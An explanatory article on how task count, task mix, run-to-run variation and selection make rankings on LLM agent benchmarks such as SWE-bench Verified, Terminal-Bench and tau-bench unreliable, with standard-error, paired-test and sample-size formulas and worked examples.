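# Test-set composition and the reliability of conclusions from LLM agent benchmarks

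## What an agent benchmark score estimates and why a conclusion can reverse

An agent benchmark is a standard test for AI systems that take many steps to complete a task, such as repairing a program or changing an airline booking. It consists of a list of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a system completes. Companies use these scores to choose models, developers use them to decide which changes to keep, and public leaderboards use them to rank systems. Rankings often depend on gaps of a few percentage points, yet 500 tasks is a lot for a benchmark, and some have only 50. A conclusion such as "agent A beats agent B" can therefore reverse when someone repeats the test with more tasks, different tasks or new attempts at the same tasks.

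### Agents, tasks and graders

An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retry rules (many papers say "harness"). The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model stops or the budget runs out. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when its environment is more complex, it needs less supervision, and the model steers the sequence of steps.

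An agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also stresses. The scaffold can have a large effect. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) cite a rise in Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2% when its developer switched to a custom scaffold.

A task is one problem with its environment and its grader, the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In the benchmark SWE-bench, for example, the tasks are real software faults taken from GitHub, a site where programmers report faults ("issues") and submit repairs. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. The issue is a request that PolyFit, a function that fits polynomial curves, handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The agent receives the issue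 text and the code as it was before the human repair, and has to write a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, which the agent does not see: tests that failed because of the fault and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The attempt succeeds only if both sets pass.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, all of it done by typing commands into a terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment), a test script, and a reference solution that proves the task is solvable. The research group Epoch AI reproduces the instruction for one task, in which the agent gets the output file of a Raman measurement, a kind of light spectrum, from a sample of graphene. The agent must fit two known peaks and write four numbers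 for each to results.json. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the task as scientific computing of medium difficulty.

The data file gives wavelengths in nanometres, but scientists usually state the positions of these peaks in wavenumbers. In an early attempt that Terminal-Bench published with its first release, the agent looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumber positions, got absurd values such as negative amplitudes, and reported that it was checking whether its results made sense. Such reports don't count towards the score, because the tests examine what the agent has left in the container.

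A run, which some documentation calls a trial, is one attempt by one agent at one task. The pass rate is the share of runs that the grader marks as successes. Papers call it pass@1 when there is one run per task. For example, the baseline agent in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, a pass rate of 58.33%.

Four benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how far such numbers can be trusted:

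- SWE-bench Verified has 500 SWE-bench tasks, all from twelve popular Python projects. Human annotators checked that the issue texts are clear and the tests fair.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 hand-written tasks, from system administration and security to machine learning.
- tau-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to change bookings within the airline's policy.
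- GAIA has 165 public tasks for a general assistant. They are questions with short factual answers, which the agent finds by searching the web, reading files and calculating.

Task lists are short because people have to write and check each task and because agents are expensive to run. Kapoor and colleagues mention a cap of $4 per run for one early SWE-bench agent. At that cap, attempting all 500 tasks once could cost up to $2,000.

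### The fixed list and the population behind it

A pass rate can estimate either how often an agent succeeds on the specific tasks in the benchmark or how often it would succeed on the wider body of work those tasks represent. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Both estimates usually start from the same average, but they differ in how uncertain that average is.

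An agent that always passes 25 of a benchmark's 50 tasks and always fails the other 25 has a success rate of exactly 50% on those tasks, because every repetition gives the same result. But 50% is only a rough estimate of its success rate on the population of similar tasks, since another 50 tasks from the same source might have included 30 that the agent can do, or 20. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) but not in generalized accuracy (on the population of similar questions).

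Most people who consult a benchmark care about the population. A company choosing a coding agent does not need it to repeat old repairs to seaborn. The fixed list is the right target for narrower purposes, such as checking that an update has not broken anything that used to work. Even then, the list has to stay fixed. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and one agent's score rose by 12.1%. Under the numbering that Terminal-Bench adopted with version 4.0, a change in the first digit means users must run their agents again. Scores also depend on computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources.

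The population of tasks also needs a description, because benchmark names tend to imply a broader range than the tasks cover. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of software engineering. According to Brand and Denain, 87% of its tasks are bug fixes, and annotators judged that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A high score is evidence about small, clearly described repairs to well-known open-source Python projects. Applying it to other work is extrapolation, and no formula for statistical error accounts for the error that may introduce.

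### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a large unseen population. On that assumption the uncertainty of a pass rate has a simple formula. If the agent's true pass rate is p, the result on one randomly drawn task is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p(1−p). Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed pass rate and the true one:

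SE = √( p(1−p) / n )

In practice one puts the observed pass rate in place of p. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side contains the true value in about 95% of repetitions. For an agent that passes half the tasks, one run each, the four benchmarks give:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 50% ± 4.4 |
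| GAIA (public tasks) | 165 | 3.9 points | 50% ± 7.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5.3 points | 50% ± 10.4 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 7.1 points | 50% ± 13.9 |

The baseline of 21 out of 36 has a standard error of 8.2 percentage points, so the last three digits of "58.33%" are noise. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, and it breaks down near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives an agent that passes 50 out of 50 tasks a standard error of zero, which is implausible.

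The usual standard error applies only to an agent's score on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark samples. Miller splits the variance into a part due to which tasks the benchmark happens to contain and a part due to the agent's inconsistency on a given task. Only the inconsistency matters for the score on the benchmark's fixed list of tasks. In his example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and inconsistency makes up two thirds of the variance. With 50 tasks and one run each, the standard error is then 7.1 points for the population and 5.8 for the fixed list.

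Repeated runs of the same task are not independent samples. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analysed 52,104 runs from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. Of the 25 adjacent pairs in the ranking, 24 were too close to separate. Treating every run as independent would have halved the width of the confidence intervals and made many of those gaps look more reliable than they are.

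### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents face separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is larger than either agent's own. Two agents that face the same tasks allow a paired comparison, which works with the difference on each task. Tasks that both pass or both fail contribute nothing to the gap. What remains are the discordant tasks, which one agent passes and the other fails. If A alone passes b tasks and B alone passes c, then with one run per task

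gap = (b − c) / n

SE of the gap ≈ √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose A passes 28 of 50 tasks and B passes 25. Both pass 21 of the tasks, only A passes 7, and only B passes 4. The gap is 6 points. Its standard error is 10.0 points if the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples, and 6.6 points if the results are paired by task, which is still larger than the gap. Pairing helps because agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so the effect of an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller calls this gain "free" because it takes no extra runs, but it does require per-task results, which a published table of averages does not contain.

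### A reversal by chance alone

Suppose agent A has a true pass rate of 50% and agent B has one of 55%, a difference that would look respectable on a leaderboard. Each agent attempts its own random sample of 50 tasks once.

The standard error is about 7 points for each score and about 10 points for the gap between them, so the true gap of 5 points is only half a standard error. A normal distribution centred half a standard error above zero has 31% of its area below zero, so the weaker agent, A, comes out ahead in about 31% of tests if a tie counts as half a win for each agent. A is strictly ahead in about 27% of tests and tied in 7%. In about 16% of tests, A leads by three or more tasks, or at least 6 points.

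With 500 tasks each, ten times as many, the standard error of the gap falls by a factor of √10, to 3.2 points. The true gap is now about 1.6 standard errors, and A comes out ahead about 6% of the time.

A reader of a published result does not know the true pass rates, but might ask whether a second test would produce the same winner. If ties are settled by a coin toss, two independent tests of 50 tasks produce different winners about 43% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. With 500 tasks, this falls to about 11%. Pairing helps here too. If both agents take the same 50 tasks and their results differ on a fifth of them on average, A's chance of coming out ahead drops from 31% to about 21%.

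The order of models can change between versions of a benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Grok 4.5 scored 79.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. On the 74 harder tasks of version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports 17.8% for Grok 4.5 and 21.1% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 also changed places. With one run per task, each of these scores would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance could easily explain both swaps. But version 3.0 also covers different kinds of work, which may suit some models better than others. The averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

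### Four sources of reversal

Conclusions reverse for four main reasons: the benchmark has too few tasks, its mix of tasks is unrepresentative, results vary between runs, and the agent was selected on the same tasks used to score it.

In the example of 50% against 55%, the problem is too few tasks. The standard error measures the resulting uncertainty, and adding tasks of the same kind reduces it but does not correct an unrepresentative mix. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from a single project, the web framework Django, and an agent that happens to suit Django keeps its advantage however many tasks are added in the same proportions. Variation between runs can reverse even a conclusion about the fixed list, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Selection inflates a score before the final test, when a developer tries many versions of an agent on the test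 tasks and reports the best. Part of that version's score is then luck, or tuning to those tasks. To guard against this, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* split the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into 36 for development and 53 that the agents doing the development could not use.

Grading errors can add to all four, whether the grader passes a faulty solution or fails a good one. The original test for the seaborn task used only data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch passed, though it fails when only x has missing values, because it removes them from each input separately and raises an error if the two then differ in length. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from tau-bench's successor in which the grader recorded a failure after the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected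 answer. One wrong verdict moves a score by 0.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark and by 2 points on a 50-task one.

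## Which tasks enter a test set and how the mix changes the answer

A benchmark's mix of tasks is largely a by-product of how people build the benchmark. They start from a large stock of real work and discard whatever they cannot run, grade or afford. Each filter removes some kinds of work more than others. If two agents have different strengths, the remaining mix can determine which one scores higher, however many tasks and runs the test contains.

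### From a code repository to a benchmark task

Benchmarks for coding agents mostly draw on GitHub, where each project keeps its code in a repository and contributors submit changes as pull requests. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic pipeline that turns pull requests into tasks. The pipeline started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories. About 153,400 passed the first filters. Of these, 21,336 became working tasks, fewer than 5% of the original number, and the benchmark uses 294 of them.

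The builders of a test set first choose which repositories to use. Badertdinov and colleagues took public projects written mostly in Python. SWE-bench uses a much narrower set of twelve popular projects, partly because people had to set up each project's software by hand. Popular projects tend to attract careful issue reports, and models have probably seen their code during training. So a pass rate on them probably overstates how well an agent would do on a company's private code.

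An automatic grader also needs tests, so builders keep only pull requests that added or changed tests. Badertdinov and colleagues also required that a pull request resolve a single issue and change between 1 and 15 files. Brand and Denain argue that such rules heavily favour small, isolated bugs. The rules exclude large redesigns and any change for which nobody wrote a test. The software then has to install. In SWE-rebench, a language model wrote the installation instructions, and they worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. Projects with unusual requirements probably failed most often.

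Three annotators screened each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, and more than two thirds of the candidates were removed. This makes the grading fairer, but it also filters out unclear requests, which are a normal part of the job and often the harder part. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark tasks with 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. It found that 88% of the real requests contained little beyond a bare statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the tasks in Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Screening is only one cause of this gap, since people also write GitHub issues more carefully than chat messages.

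Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the tasks to match the real mix, leaving the code and the tests unchanged. The pass rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average, a drop too consistent to be explained by chance. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but chance may explain that change because it had trailed the two models it overtook by a point or less.

The date of collection matters because SWE-bench has not changed since October 2023. Half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain, and some of the code relies on Python features that are going out of use. Newer models have also had more chance to see the issues and their fixes in training, which biases any comparison between an old model and a new one. Badertdinov and colleagues respond by collecting new tasks continuously, but scores from different months then no longer refer to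 the same tasks.

Benchmark developers also remove tasks to reduce the cost of evaluation. SWE-bench Lite, for example, has 300 of the original 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench's website describes the selection as preserving the original distribution and range of difficulty while focusing on self-contained bug fixes, but these aims conflict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page points out that leaving out even a few tasks that will not run can matter if those tasks are unusually hard or easy. Omitting k of n tasks can change a score by at most k/n, so omitting 10 of 500 can change it by at most 2 percentage points.

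A builder who wants a harder benchmark may keep only the tasks that a particular model failed, but this handicaps that model. Suppose models X and Y each pass 50 of 100 candidate tasks. Both pass 35 of them, X alone passes 15, and Y alone passes another 15. The 50 tasks that X failed include the 15 that only Y passed, so on this set Y scores 30% and X scores zero, although they tied on the full hundred. If some of X's failures were bad luck, it will pass a few of these tasks on a fresh run, but its systematic weaknesses will still be over-represented. Closely related models may share those weaknesses and be handicapped too.

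Selecting tasks that models fail also raises the share of faulty tasks. Brand and Denain inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid, compared with an estimated 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark. It is safer to raise difficulty by selecting tasks on a feature that does not depend on any model's results, such as the time a human engineer would need. If a builder does filter on one model's failures, that model should be left out of the ranking.

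### SWE-bench Verified and its small subsets

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) counts the tasks from each repository in SWE-bench Verified and in its own 100-task subset of that benchmark. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) lists every task in SWE-bench Verified Mini, a popular 50-task subset.

| Repository | Verified | Zhao and colleagues' subset | Verified Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
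| Django | 231 | 33 | 25 |
| SymPy | 75 | 11 | 0 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 7 | 25 |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 9 | 0 |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Astropy | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| xarray | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| pytest | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Pylint | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Requests | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| seaborn | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flask | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 50 |

SWE-bench Verified has an uneven mix of tasks, and benchmarks that reuse its tasks inherit the imbalance. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in conversation with a simulated user, lists this as a limitation.

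Marius Hobbhahn's Verified Mini is even more lopsided. It needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB, and Ding and Zhang describe it as having roughly the same distribution of performance, test pass rates and difficulty as the full set, but its mix of repositories is very different. Sphinx, a documentation tool, supplies 9% of Verified and half of Mini. Ten projects that together make up 45% of Verified have no tasks in Mini. The other half of Mini comes from Django, and 24 of those 25 tasks have pull-request numbers between 11790 and 12774, so they come from a short period in the project's history.

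Keeping only two projects saves space because tasks from the same project share much of their software. The software company LogicStar found a way to save space without dropping any project. It puts the full set at 240 GiB and traced that size to hundreds of nearly identical copies of the same repositories, so it stores only what changed between one copy and the next.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a paper on a project that compares agents by accuracy and cost, describes Mini as a random subset of Verified, but Mini contains only Django and Sphinx tasks. A random draw of 50 tasks would contain about 23 from Django, 4 from Sphinx and 23 from other repositories, and the probability of drawing only Django and Sphinx tasks is less than one in ten trillion. The project's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, ranks 33 combinations of model and scaffold on these tasks and marks those with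 the best accuracy for their cost. Someone who used that ranking to choose a general coding agent would be relying on tasks from two repositories, and on a set too small to detect any but large differences.

Researchers have also used such sets to develop agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own software, and benchmark scores guide which versions are developed further. The first ten test tasks, which check basic functionality, all come from Django. The next 50, meant to estimate general effectiveness, come from Django and Sphinx.

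*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) followed that choice with a set of 25 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks, 48 of which are also in Verified Mini. The paper used the set to test whether improvements carry over to tasks not used in development. Its method, ELITE, averaged 73.3%, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for two methods that had received feedback from SWE-bench Pro tasks. A second test, on short programming exercises in six languages, gave a similar result. The first result is evidence of transfer to Django and Sphinx, but the abstract reports it as a score on SWE-bench Verified, so a reader could easily compare it with scores on all 500 tasks.

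Ding and Zhang were more careful with their main results, which they obtained on the full benchmark. They used Mini to justify details of their method, in one case based on scores of 60% and 58%, a difference of one task.

### A reversal without chance

Suppose agent A passes 70% of Django tasks and 40% of all other tasks, while agent B passes 60% and 52%. Treat these as exact long-run rates, so that luck plays no part. If Django's share of the test set is w, then, in percentage points,

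score of A = 40 + 30w

score of B = 52 + 8w

The scores are equal when w is 12/22, or about 55%. B leads below that share and A leads above it.

| Test set | Django share | A | B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues' subset | 33% | 49.9% | 54.6% | B by 4.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46% | 53.9% | 55.7% | B by 1.8 points |
| A set with more Django tasks | 70% | 61.0% | 57.6% | A by 3.4 points |
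| Django only | 100% | 70.0% | 60.0% | A by 10 points |

All four rows are correct answers to different questions.

Half of Verified Mini's tasks come from Django, which is below the switching point, so the formula puts B ahead by one point. But the formula assumes that the other half is a typical mix of the remaining projects, and in Mini it is all Sphinx. Suppose A passes 60% of Sphinx tasks and B passes 40%. To keep their overall non-Django rates at 40% and 52%, A and B would have to pass about 36% and 54% of tasks from the other ten projects. A would then lead on Mini, 65% to 50%, while B would still lead on Verified, even though the two sets have nearly the same share of Django tasks.

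The same arithmetic works for any number of groups. If group k makes up a share w_k of the test and A's lead in that group is d_k, then

A's overall lead = Σ w_k d_k

Changing the groups' shares cannot put B ahead if A leads in every group, but if each leads in some groups, either can come out ahead overall, depending on the mix. Moving a share m of the total weight between groups changes the overall lead by at most m times the difference between the largest and smallest d_k. In the Django example, the two leads are +10 and −12 points, a difference of 22, so raising Django's share from 46% to 70% moves 24% of the weight and changes the overall lead by about 5 points.

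### How much resampling changes rankings in practice

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) reports a direct experiment on this question, using language models that answered single questions without acting as agents. The paper introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items in ten languages. A classifier labels each item by subject, required skill, and whether it depends on a particular culture. The experiment used 15 open-weight models, with 32,954 items in English and 21,541 in Korean.

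The researchers ran 100 simulations, building test sets of 1,000 items under four sampling rules. One rule drew items at random, another stratified them by subject, and the other two copied the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena, two established tests of general ability. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

A model's accuracy varied across the four rules by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and by at most 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. The researchers also compared the ranks each model received under each pair of rules, making 90 comparisons per language (15 models times six pairs). After a correction for the number of tests, the distribution of ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones.

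The accuracy figures are more informative than the significance results. With 100 simulated test sets per rule, a significance test can detect a very small shift in a model's typical rank, so "53.3% significant" does not mean that half the ranking changed. The paper notes that the overall structure of a leaderboard can survive while individual models swap places. Swaps happen because the order of models depends on the subject. Between science and the art and sports category, 29.5% of model pairs change order.

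Whether agents are more or less sensitive to the mix than this is an open question. Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks, and a single project can dominate them, so the mix can matter more. But if one agent is better at almost everything, it will stay ahead under most changes of mix.

### Choosing a target and correcting the mix

All the remedies depend on a stated target population, which is the work the score should represent. A company could classify its last year of software requests by project, type of change and size, and use those proportions as its target. BenchHub lets users specify such a profile. With a profile for an English-language legal chatbot, the top model changed from Qwen3-Next-80B to the smaller Qwen3-30B. Classifying the tasks takes work, and a score for one company's mix is hard to compare with anyone else's.

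In stratified sampling, the builder divides the available tasks into groups, or strata, and draws a set number from each at random. If these numbers follow the target proportions, the ordinary average estimates the agent's average score on the target mix. The gain in precision is usually modest. For agent A in the Django example, the difference between Django and other tasks accounts for only 9% of the variance on Verified, so stratifying a 100-task sample lowers the standard error from 5.0 to 4.8 points. The greater benefit is that stratifying ensures no important group is missing.

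Tasks have to be drawn at random within each group. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which also concerns self-improving coding agents, used ChatGPT to "randomly" choose 60 "representative" tasks from each of two benchmarks. The paper lists the chosen tasks, which helps, but nobody knows how likely ChatGPT was to pick any given task. A few lines of code with a published random seed would have taken less effort and made each task's chance of selection known.

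Reweighting corrects a test that someone has already run. It multiplies the pass rate in each stratum, p_k, by that stratum's share of the target, W_k, and adds up the results. With n_k independent tasks in each stratum,

reweighted score = Σ W_k p_k

SE = √( Σ W_k² p_k(1−p_k) / n_k )

Reweighting needs no new runs, but it reduces precision because some tasks count more than others. If task i has weight v_i, the set is about as informative as (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i² equally weighted tasks. Reweighting also cannot represent a stratum that has no tasks in the set, such as SymPy or Matplotlib in Verified Mini.

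Reporting results by stratum lets readers apply their own weights and see whether the same agent leads in every stratum. But small strata give imprecise pass rates. A pass rate near 50% on seven Sphinx tasks has a standard error of 19 percentage points, and Flask's single task can only give 0% or 100%. It is better to merge small strata before looking at the results, because merging them afterwards makes it easy to choose a grouping that supports a preferred conclusion.

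Researchers can also compare the tasks that a filter kept with those it removed. Kim and colleagues compared the 381 tasks they kept with the 848 they excluded and found that the kept tasks were not easier, did not need smaller repairs, and were not concentrated in particular repositories. This check takes little work when results for the excluded tasks already exist, but it can only detect differences in the features that researchers choose to compare.

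### Proportional sampling or equal coverage

A subset of Verified can keep the original proportions or give each repository similar weight. A proportional sample of 100 tasks would include about 46 from Django and 15 from SymPy, and probably none from seaborn or Flask. This is the right design for estimating an agent's score on all 500 tasks. Keeping the proportions has little value for other purposes, because they reflect which projects had enough suitable pull requests rather than how much of the world's Python work concerns Django.

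Equal coverage is suited to testing whether an agent can handle many different projects. Strictly equal coverage would require eight or nine tasks from each repository, but seaborn has only two and Flask has one. It would also give small projects more influence than most users would want.

Zhao and colleagues compared three models in six scaffolds on a subset of a larger benchmark. They drew the first tasks to balance the repositories and later ones to match the full benchmark's proportions of repository and difficulty. This compromise reduced Django's share of tasks from 46% to 33% and kept at least one task from every repository. They state that their pass rates describe the subset and do not estimate performance on the full benchmark.

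A reader with the per-task results could easily get such an estimate by reweighting them by repository. This would lose little precision, because by the formula above the 100 tasks would give about the same precision as 86 equally weighted ones. The compromise is therefore a good default for a subset of this size, since it also covers projects that a proportional sample might miss.

Converting this subset's mix to Verified's moves 19% of the weight between repositories, and that figure is enough to judge some of the study's comparisons without reweighting. With Qwen3-Coder, the OpenHands scaffold solved 63 tasks and AutoCodeRover solved 19, a gap of 44 points. The change of mix could move that gap by at most 38 points, even if one scaffold passed everything in some repositories and nothing in others while the other scaffold did the opposite, so OpenHands would still lead. OpenHands's lead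 over OpenCode, at 63 to 61, is much less secure. If that lead were 11 points larger in OpenHands's best repositories than in its worst, the change of mix could be enough to reverse the result.

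## How many tasks a comparison needs

A test set can have the right mix of tasks and still be too small to show which of two agents is better. The number of tasks it needs depends on the gap in overall performance between the agents, how often their results differ on individual tasks, and whether many of the tasks come from the same source.

### The exact test on discordant tasks

In a paired comparison, only the discordant tasks, which just one of the two agents passes, can favour either agent. If the agents are equally good, each discordant task is as likely to favour A as B. The number that favour A then behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the observed split with that expectation. If A alone passes b tasks and B alone passes c, and b is the larger number, the exact version of the test gives

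p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses)

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the agents are equally good. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. In the earlier example of 28 passes against 25 on 50 tasks, A alone passed 7 tasks and B alone passed 4. That gives p = 0.55, so the result is no evidence that A is better.

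The p-value is smallest when all m discordant tasks favour the same agent. The formula then reduces to

p = 2(1/2)^m

With five discordant tasks the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, and with six it is 0.031, so a significant result needs at least six. A gap smaller than 6/n therefore cannot be significant on a benchmark of n tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses this limit to judge seven agent benchmarks. The limit is 12 percentage points on a 50-task benchmark, 6.7 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 1.2 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

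Agents rarely reach that best case, because the weaker one usually passes a few tasks that the stronger one fails. Each of those raises the lead that A needs:

| Tasks only B passes | Tasks only A must pass | Lead needed | Gap on a 50-task benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 points |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 14 points |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 16 points |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 points |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 26 points |

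### A nine-task comparison

The blog post *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (Bob, 2026) describes what can happen when a test is much smaller than this. Bob ran an agent with the small model Haiku 4.5 on nine test scenarios, once with a library of more than 130 written lessons about how to work and once without it. The agent passed all nine scenarios with the lessons and six without them, and Bob published the result as a 33% improvement.

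The agent with lessons passed every task, so the other version's three failures are the only discordant tasks. This gives p = 2(1/2)³ = 0.25, the probability that three fair coins all land on the same side. With nine tasks, the smallest difference that can be significant is 67 points, or six tasks, so the result would not have been significant even if the lessons had prevented five failures instead of three.

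The next day Bob repeated the test twice. Both versions passed eight of nine scenarios in one trial and seven of nine in the other. Bob withdrew the claim and noted that the three scenarios behind the original gap had already given inconsistent results in earlier tests. The lessons may still help, because a test this small could easily miss a small benefit. Repeating the same nine scenarios reduces the noise from individual runs but cannot show whether the lessons help on other work.

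### Planning the number of tasks

Besides checking that a test clears the floor, someone planning it needs to know how likely it is to detect a real gap.

The standard error for a paired comparison, given earlier in terms of task counts, can also be written as √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of discordant tasks, g is the gap, and n is the number of tasks.

An observed gap is significant, on the usual normal approximation, if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting g equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

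n = 7.84(d − g²) / g²

Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of tasks needed to detect a gap between two agents' scores. With pass-or-fail results and one run per task, if the agents disagree on 20% of tasks, it takes about 150 tasks to detect a 10-point gap, about 620 for a 5-point gap and about 3,900 for a 2-point gap.

In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. But the example assumes that scores don't vary randomly between attempts. If each question gets one pass-or-fail attempt, and scores vary as much as Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, the same comparison needs about 3,900 questions.

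Most people use a benchmark that already exists, so they need the formula the other way round. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time:

g = 2.8 √( d / (n + 7.84) )

| Benchmark | Tasks | Floor (6/n) | If agents disagree on 10% | On 20% | On 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.2 points | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
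| GAIA (public tasks) | 165 | 3.6 points | 6.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 6.7 points | 9.0 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 points | none | 16.5 | 20.2 |

The table has no value for tau-bench Airline at 10% because the agents would disagree on only about five tasks, too few for a significant result even if all five favoured the same agent.

A test can detect a gap smaller than its minimum detectable difference, but with less than 80% probability. A gap 70% as large has a 50% chance of being detected, and a gap half as large has a chance of about 29%.

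The formula somewhat underestimates the minimum detectable difference for small sets, because the exact test is stricter than the normal approximation. *SudoBench* (2026), a 45-scenario benchmark on authorization for agents, gives minimum detectable differences for the exact test of 18.5 points with 10 discordant scenarios and 42.4 points with all 45 discordant. The formula gives 18.2 and 38.5 points.

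### How often agents disagree

The discordant share depends on the two agents as well as on the benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) illustrates this with systems that answer questions about videos. One type of change to a system altered the outcome on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. On the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from that type of change was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another type that altered more answers. Comparing two versions of one agent may likewise take fewer tasks than comparing two unrelated agents, if the versions' results seldom differ.

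Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, used the public results for SWE-bench Verified to count the tasks that one agent passed and another failed. Among the 29 pairs of adjacently ranked agents in the top thirty, the median pair disagreed on 61 of the 500 tasks, or 12%. The two leaders, which each passed 396 tasks, disagreed on only 36.

Such low disagreement makes a given gap easier to detect, but the gaps are also tiny, with a median of one task. By the formula above, detecting a true gap of 0.2 points between agents that disagree on 12% of tasks would take about 240,000 tasks. None of the 29 gaps was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.545.

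The top ten agents in this ranking all pass the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail the same 51. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks and rescored the top thirty agents on the 209 tasks that some of the top twenty pass and others fail. The spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the gaps between adjacent agents were still not significant. A paired test already leaves out the tasks on which two agents agree, so removing them saves money and makes the gaps look larger but adds no evidence.

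New tasks help most if the agents disagree on them and one agent wins most of the disagreements. For two agents that disagree on 54 of 500 tasks, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 900 tasks would be enough to show a significant difference if the stronger agent won 60% of the disagreements. If the split were nearly even, as is typical of agents ranked next to each other at the top, about 26,000 tasks would be needed. Both estimates are for a gap that only just reaches significance, so a test with 80% power would need roughly twice as many tasks.

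### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard can distinguish

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers a broader check because it runs many agents on many benchmarks with the same software and publishes the logs. Its paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or almost $2 per run. That cost helps explain why short task lists are attractive.

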